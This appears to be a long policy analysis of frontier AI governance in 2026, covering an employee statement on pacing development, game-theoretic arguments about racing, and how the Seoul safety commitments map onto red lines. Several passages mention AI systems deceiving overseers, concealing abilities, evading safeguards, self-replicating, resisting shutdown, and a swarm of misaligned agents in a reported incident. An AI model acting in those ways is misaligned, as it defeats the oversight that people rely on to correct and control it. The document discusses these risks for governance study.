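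SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 signatories on the first day, 28 July. The statement's website soon listed 1,171, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August, about 25 times the number of company employees who signed the Global Call. The signatories came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and from smaller developers such as Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories.

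The signatories were also unusually senior. Besides Amodei, the twenty names at the top of the list include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, OpenAI's chief research officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. None of the twenty works for a Chinese company, and neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is among them. Dawn Song, who signed the IDAIS statement in Venice as a Berkeley professor, signed this one as a vice-president of AI research at Meta.

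The signatures are better evidence of a view shared across the companies than of staff putting pressure on management. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* also quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI, which said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with the company's public position.

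The signatories had several reasons to turn to Washington, including competition law. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking that law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead warns that this risk may deter companies even from safety cooperation that is clearly beneficial. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead concludes that US antitrust law might prevent a pause.

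A government can also check on companies that don't trust each other, and it can negotiate with China, which no company can do on behalf of the others. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation and leave the international agreement for later. That looks more realistic than doing both at once, since the leading American companies fall under a single government.

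### Why no company wants to slow down alone

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A company might not stop even if everyone who runs it would like the whole industry to slow down.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to wait three months before training their next model or to race ahead. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and combine a company's profit with its share of the damage if something goes wrong.

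| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B waits, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by waiting. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by waiting. The same payoffs apply to B, so each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

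Everyone at both companies could sign a statement that it would be better if both waited. The statement would be true, but it wouldn't change any number in the table, so both companies would still race.

Racing gains a company 2 in either case, so waiting becomes the better choice if the expected fine (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) is more than 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 20. Weak inspection thus requires very heavy fines, which a legislature may not be willing to pass.

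Verification can help even without a fine, as long as the other company can respond quickly. Suppose A and B face the same choice every quarter for a year, and each plans to wait until it learns that the other is racing. If nobody can tell that A is racing, it can race for all four quarters and collect 32, compared with 24 for waiting. If evaluators expose A after the first quarter, B starts racing too, and A collects 8 once and then 3 in each remaining quarter, for a total of 17, which is less than it would have collected by waiting.

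This stops working near a known end point. A company that waits for three quarters and races in the last gets 26, because its rival has no time left to respond. A developer that expects automated research to put it permanently ahead might well see the next few months as the last quarter.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could respond to dangerous test results, describes four versions of a pause. In the first, companies pause voluntarily, and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. The third adds a single auditor who tests several companies' models, and all of the companies pause if one model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. A statement by employees could add some public pressure in the first version, but it does not provide the auditor needed for the third or the law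 needed for the fourth.

The dispute over military uses of AI in early 2026 is a real example of the problem. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected while their own employees were signing the letter against it.

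### How a statement could still help

The table assumes that a company gains by racing while its rival waits, but leaders who seriously fear an accident may disagree. If we lower the payoff for racing against a company that waits from 8 to 5, each company would prefer to wait if it were sure the other would wait, but would still race if it expected the other to race.

With these numbers, A should wait if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to wait. A statement that raised A's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent would therefore lead A to wait, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

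John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed "Pacing the Frontier" because it helps to establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government became involved.

The weakness of the reply is that a company gives up very little by signing. Even with the friendlier numbers, a company that secretly meant to race would gladly sign to get its rival to wait, because it would then get 5 instead of 3. Signatures from over a thousand employees are harder to fake than one from a chief executive, but they show what the staff think, and the staff don't set the training schedule. A rival would learn more from seeing a company give something up.

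Two companies slowed down alone in 2026, though briefly. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Anthropic put off a training run by at least six weeks. So Gao's claim is too strong if it covers every delay. It is more plausible for longer delays. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks uses up a good part of a lead.

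### What the chief executives called for

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in his own name, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities.

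He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take on its own. That was a sensible place to start because evaluators could later check whether companies kept to a common limit.

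Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Altman also agreed and said he would commit to similar outside oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Hassabis backed the general direction. President Trump did not back it, and blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that would not happen. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes similar resistance elsewhere in Washington.

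The White House accord on audits and internal controls followed on 29 September, and Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it also covers board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. That summary did not include the slowdown Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier.

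On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

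OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman published a memo on the same day. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the two want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. The IDAIS signatories in Venice had proposed something similar two years earlier, but the resemblance alone is weak evidence that they influenced the memo. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

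David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to shut out small ones. Audits and evaluators cost about the same for companies of any size, so they are a bigger burden for a startup. Sacks was especially worried about the many small custom models that businesses use.

The cost argument is sound as far as it goes, and a badly drafted law could well have that effect. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two of Amodei's positions that don't fit the charge well. Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company hoping to use regulation to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

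Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the source but draws a different conclusion from Sacks. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. On this view, the remedy is to give Amodei less power over the outcome, which is an argument for regulation by someone else.

### Resignations and dismissals

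On 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

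Coxon's departure drew a lot of attention and may have affected when Amodei published. It is less likely to have led to the plan itself, because Amodei did not give it as one of his two reasons, and four days is a short time to arrange for outsiders to work inside a company.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

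On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both accounts. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

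Outsiders can't settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. But it matters to anyone who hopes staff will hold a company to its limits. The three wrote that they feared the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, employees may still sign statements that management supports but keep quiet about a particular model, where their knowledge would be most useful.

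Yoshua Bengio, one of the four IDAIS conveners, published his advice to such employees on 8 October in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is strongest for people with scarce skills, since their departure slows the company down, can draw public attention, as Coxon's did, and frees them to speak.

The case for staying depends on who would replace the person who leaves. If a safety researcher's replacement cares less about the risks, the company trains the same model with weaker tests. People inside can also find problems that outsiders would never see. These reasons seem persuasive for someone who runs the tests or helps write the safety framework, but much less so for someone like Coxon, who worked on making the models more capable.

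Employees also exert pressure when they choose where to work. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. This is a chief executive's flattering account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is believable because developers compete hard for researchers. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits.

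### Changes in company policy

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have attributed a policy change to the resignations or dismissals. The clearest change, bringing in outside evaluators, followed Amodei's September essay. Anthropic began working with them that autumn. OpenAI's chief executive promised something similar within hours of the essay, and the company announced agreements with four outside evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). A rival's public commitment appears to have influenced OpenAI more than any list of signatures did.

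"Pacing the Frontier" may still have had some influence at Anthropic. Amodei took the title of his essay and the name of his goal from the employees' statement, and linked to it. Such borrowing is decent evidence that a text influenced a decision. But Amodei had signed the statement himself, so it is impossible to tell whether his staff persuaded him or he already agreed with them. The statement also doesn't mention embedded evaluators, and he gave other reasons for acting.

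The other documented change is that Anthropic delayed a training run, moving the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei said the delay would give the company time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had caused it. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei may have had those employees in mind, but he didn't credit them with the decision.

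He called six weeks a substantial delay in such a close race. Investors seem not to have minded. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, and investors might react differently to a longer delay. Still, a company that slows down a little may lose less than the argument about racing suggests.

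## How the Seoul commitments are meant to limit training and release

Two years before "Pacing the Frontier", the largest companies whose staff signed it had made a firmer promise as companies. On 21 May 2024, during a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the closest that American frontier developers have come to signing a red line. Each developer promised to decide what level of risk it would find intolerable, and not to build or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level.

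### Who signed

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the original signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. AGORA's editors class this text, unlike the early IDAIS statements, as applying mainly to the private sector.

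Four more companies joined later: the chipmaker NVIDIA, the American coding startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the last additions to 7 February 2025, a few days before the next summit opened in Paris.

### What the companies promised

The only deadline in the text is for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit. Eight numbered clauses describe what the framework should cover and how the company should act on it.

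Under clause I, a company commits to assessing the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. A company that tested only finished models could therefore argue that it had complied. The company also commits to considering the results of outside evaluations, as appropriate.

Under Clause II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", explains how it chose them, gives examples, and monitors how close its models are to them. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, and align its thresholds with any relevant international agreement that government has joined.

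Through that last condition, the red-line statements could indirectly affect company policy. If governments concluded the agreement that the Global Call asks for, the Seoul signatories would already have promised to match it. The UK government reported at the end of the summit that 27 countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, but the countries left setting those thresholds for later.

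In clause III, companies commit to explaining how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or protecting its weights from theft. Under clause IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may continue only if it assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

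The other clauses support these four. Companies promise to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign people and resources to the work (VI). They also promise to disclose how they carry out these commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit (VII), and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models (VIII). Separately, the signatories affirm a list of good practices, such as reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

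Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for its model to help a biology student produce a dangerous virus. Its tests show that the model can give that help, so it adds filters to block such questions, tightens its security and tests again. If it now judges the remaining risk to be below its threshold, it may release the model. If no filter works well enough, it must withhold the model or stop developing it. Because the same company chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the filters, a little optimism at any of these steps would be enough for the model to be released.

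The law firm Freshfields also reads the commitments as letting each company decide which risks it considers intolerable. The signatories set up no body to hear complaints and agreed on no penalty. Their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" may evolve, as long as they publish the reasons. Read literally, this lets a company revise even its promise to hold back a dangerous model.

The definitions also give companies some latitude. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer can exempt a model by describing it as less capable. The signatories did not define deployment, which mattered when Google released a model it called experimental.

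### The thresholds beside the Beijing red lines

The Beijing statement came out two months before the Seoul commitments, but the companies did not have to adopt its five red lines. The table shows which of those lines the companies' current frameworks cover anyway. It splits the line on autonomous replication or improvement into two rows because companies treat the two abilities differently.

| Beijing red line | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
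|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | No threshold since 2024 | Under study, no threshold | None found | General loss-of-control provisions | None found |
| Self-improvement | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | General loss-of-control provisions | None found |
| Power seeking | Partly, as sabotage | Partly, as resisting shutdown; no threshold | Partly, as misalignment | General loss-of-control provisions | None found |
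| Weapons of mass destruction | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | None | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Deceiving overseers | Partly, as sabotage | Under study, no threshold | Partly, as misalignment | General loss-of-control provisions | Unclear |

Anthropic's column follows version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's follows the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. That version may soon be replaced, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. The other three columns rely mainly on outside assessments of the frameworks, so a gap in those columns is less certain.

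Only the red line on weapons has a threshold at all five companies. Evaluators can measure this risk fairly directly with uplift studies. None of the companies has a separate threshold for power seeking, which is understandable given how vaguely the Beijing signatories worded that line.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added research categories for models that conceal their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent their own shutdown. These categories commit OpenAI to study the dangers, but no test result in them requires the company to hold back a model. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a checkpoint that called for more testing, reasoning that the ability, at the level first considered, did not justify stronger safeguards.

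The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's main safety policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, the Beijing line its models have come closest to crossing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic doesn't ignore the danger, and says its other policies deal with risks that this one doesn't cover.

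Even where a threshold covers the same subject as a red line, it usually has a different effect. OpenAI's top threshold for hacking, called Critical, is close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached this threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. The Beijing signatories wanted nobody to build a model that could do this and also cause heavy financial losses, as Astra probably could. OpenAI's framework called for stronger safeguards, and the company went on preparing the model for release.

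Companies also define the same red line differently. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain.

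Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress fivefold for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the second test applies too late, because seven months at that pace would bring almost three years of ordinary progress. The essay also objects that OpenAI never specifies how many months count as "several", and that no outside evaluator tested its GPT-5.5 model for self-improvement. The timing objection is fair to the second test but weaker against the threshold as a whole, because a model could meet the first test before any acceleration had lasted several months.

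Anthropic sets its threshold at a smaller acceleration, but its promise to stop is more conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company used to commit to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It now presents the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. These conditions are hard to reconcile with clause IV, which has no exception for competition, although Anthropic did publish its reasons for the change.

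### How many companies kept the promise to publish

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted nothing published by the other six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

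The newest entry in METR's *Published company policies* is the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. That month, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

A published framework can still commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34, OpenAI next at 33 and Cohere lowest at 8.

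Some of the shortfall comes from the standard, which the researchers call aspirational. Because airlines and reactor operators have had decades to develop their methods, it is fairer to compare AI companies with each other. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 per cent, almost three times the median, so immature science can't explain all of the gap.

Companies have little good practice to copy on thresholds, though. The same imaginary company would score only 28 per cent on risk analysis, the part of the study that covers thresholds. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, which is roughly what clause II asks for. Many frameworks used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and left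 it unclear who would decide.

The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. Anthropic's score is for an older policy, version 2.2. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent.

The Future of Life Institute assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table lists these grades beside the SaferAI scores.

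| Company | Signed at Seoul or later | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No framework | F | F |
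| Alibaba Cloud | No | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | F | F |

The two assessments agree about the leaders, but they are not independent, because the institute's own panel graded the frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and evidence. The institute also campaigns for strict limits on AI, and its panel includes Stuart Russell, an IDAIS convener, so its view that the frameworks have "weak teeth" is unsurprising. However, Stelling and colleagues' analysis of the wording supports that view.

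Signing the commitments is a poor predictor of a company's grade on its own. Z.ai signed and Alibaba Cloud didn't, yet both got a D- for their frameworks. Mistral, which signed, did no better than DeepSeek, which didn't. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to the regulations they work under. The companies with better grades all signed, but Anthropic had published its policy eight months before Seoul, so that policy wasn't a result of the commitments.

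Stelling and colleagues found the clearest mismatch between promises and conduct at xAI. The company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. In August, xAI published the final version without those thresholds. There is no evidence that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a company that writes its own limits could remove them when a model exceeds them.

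### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over the commitments concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models by "meaningful margins". It published no account of its safety tests. Within days it made the model available to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, who leads product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental. Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for its full launch. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that, by not publishing the card, Google had broken promises it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit. Google did not answer the magazine's questions about whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

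Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. An expert on AI governance called its safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April it published a 17-page version with test results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. This version mentioned outside testers without naming them.

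Four months later, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. The letter accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that the signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the government agencies and others who test each model, with dates.

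Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the British institute and other outside testers rigorously checked its models. It told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said it had given the model to the British institute only after the March release.

In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the campaign group PauseAI accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of clause I, on assessing risks before deployment, and of explicitly violating clause VIII, on explaining what part outsiders play.

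The charge under clause I is weak, and PauseAI was wise to refer only to the clause's spirit. Google says it tested the model before release. The clause sets no deadline for publishing the results and leaves the use of outside evaluations to the company's judgement.

The charge under clause VIII is stronger. Google used outside testers but for months would not say publicly whether the government was among them, even when reporters asked. Google could reply that the clause requires only a general explanation of how outsiders take part, not the names of those who tested each model. That reading is defensible, but it would leave the public knowing very little.

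I find the parliamentarians most persuasive on the meaning of deployment. A model that hundreds of millions of people can use for free is deployed in any ordinary sense, and its risks don't depend on whether the company calls it experimental. But the Seoul signatories left the term undefined, and nobody had the authority to settle its meaning.

Some other companies had worse records than Google. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind is based in London, but that it was also worried about other companies. OpenAI published a safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing it. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model", which the Seoul definition of frontier AI arguably allows. In the 2026 index, Google DeepMind got a B- for sharing information, compared with a D+ for Meta and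 a D for xAI.

### Whether a company can bind itself

Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working". The argument is that a limit binds a company only if the company can't move it when it becomes inconvenient, but under the Seoul commitments each company sets its own limit, measures its own models and may revise the limit afterwards. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

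Defenders of the commitments can reply that outsiders can hold a company to a published promise. Without one, the parliamentarians would have had no written commitment to cite against Google when it stayed silent about its tests. Stelling and colleagues add that assessments can embarrass companies into improving, and that one company's commitment makes it harder for another to call the same step impractical. Legislators can also build on a published framework, and California can now fine a large developer for violating its own.

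The Google case partly supports this reply. Outsiders could see the release date and that the document was missing, so they could complain within two weeks, and they eventually learned who some of the testers were. The promise in clause IV is much harder to check. To know whether a company has kept a model's risks below its threshold, an outsider needs a measurable threshold and test results that the company hasn't selected. Stelling and colleagues found few measurable thresholds, and companies still control most of the test results, although the evaluators who began working inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 may change that.

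I think the objection is right about the promise to stop but too sweeping about the rest. The companies wrote at Seoul that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", and they could do more to make that true. The essay on OpenAI's self-improvement threshold suggests halting when a model can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a person two months, as measured by METR's method and judged by an independent body. Using a single measure like this could mislead, because a model might do well on METR's tasks without being able to improve itself. OpenAI would also still have to agree to it, but would no longer be the only judge of whether it had crossed its own threshold.

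## What the Chinese companies' commitments add

Three of the twenty companies that joined the Seoul commitments are Chinese: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI. None of them had a safety framework on METR's December 2025 list. All three have also signed the AIIA commitments, along with fourteen other Chinese companies. Those commitments cover much more of China's AI industry but contain no promise to stop training a model or withhold one.

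### What the three Seoul signatories have done

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, supplied a statement for the UK government's announcement of the Seoul commitments. But the company still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026, so outsiders don't know what level of risk it would find intolerable or whether any of its models has reached that level.

Z.ai has been more open in other ways. It was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey on safety practices, which five of the nine companies in the index answered. The institute credits Z.ai with some measures for handling incidents and limiting the dangers of models used inside the company. But it criticized Z.ai's plans for highly advanced systems, writing that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

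Z.ai's clearest act of restraint came on 14 August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying weights.

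Anyone can now download the weights. Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the stage after pretraining. This is slightly odd, because Axios reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws. Z.ai may have been surprised by how well the model could turn a flaw into a working attack, where the card shows the largest gains.

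The card describes at length how Z.ai measured the model's abilities, but it includes no safety test results and gives no level of hacking ability at which Z.ai would have kept the weights private. Z.ai delayed the release without saying what would have made it cancel.

Z.ai could answer that the Seoul commitments never applied to GLM-5.3, because they cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model scored 42.3 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge, behind some older American models. On CyberGym, which tests finding known security flaws, it scored 84.5 per cent in Z.ai's own measurements, just above the 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. A company that judges the frontier by overall ability can therefore exempt a model that matches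 the leading models in its most dangerous skill.

MiniMax is still training large models, so its promise still matters. TMTPost's *【数智周报】外媒：DeepSeek正自研AI推理芯片* reported in July 2026 that MiniMax planned a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of GLM-5.3. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade MiniMax, so the company gets less outside scrutiny than Z.ai.

01.AI no longer develops frontier models and now sells decision-making tools, as Chang (2026) reports in *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot*. In January 2025, it moved most of its pretraining and infrastructure staff to Alibaba Cloud and gave up on developing very large general models, according to Huxiu's *零一万物放弃基座模型预训练，全面转向政企AI定制化服务* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* that the company now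 fine-tunes open-weight models and packages them with data software for businesses.

Pressing 01.AI for a framework now would achieve little. But most of the people who trained its models went to Alibaba Cloud, which has never joined the Seoul commitments. 01.AI's promise applies only to 01.AI, so it stopped covering their work when they left.

### The developers that never joined Seoul

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and StepFun have not joined the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. Singer doesn't think the companies' absence necessarily showed a lack of interest, since they may have lacked time or wanted approval from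 Beijing first.

Their absence limits what Z.ai can achieve by holding a model back. On Z.ai's CyberGym figures, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 83.3 per cent, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 80.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max 78.5. Someone who wanted help finding flaws during those two weeks in August could have used these models instead. GLM-5.3 had a clearer lead in building attacks. Axios reports that on ExploitBench, which tests that skill, it trailed only Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai tested.

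Some companies that did not join the Seoul commitments to the British and South Korean governments have been careful anyway. Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for offensive hacking, according to an October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba discloses more than its peers about how prone its models are to misaligned behaviour.

### What the AIIA commitments contain

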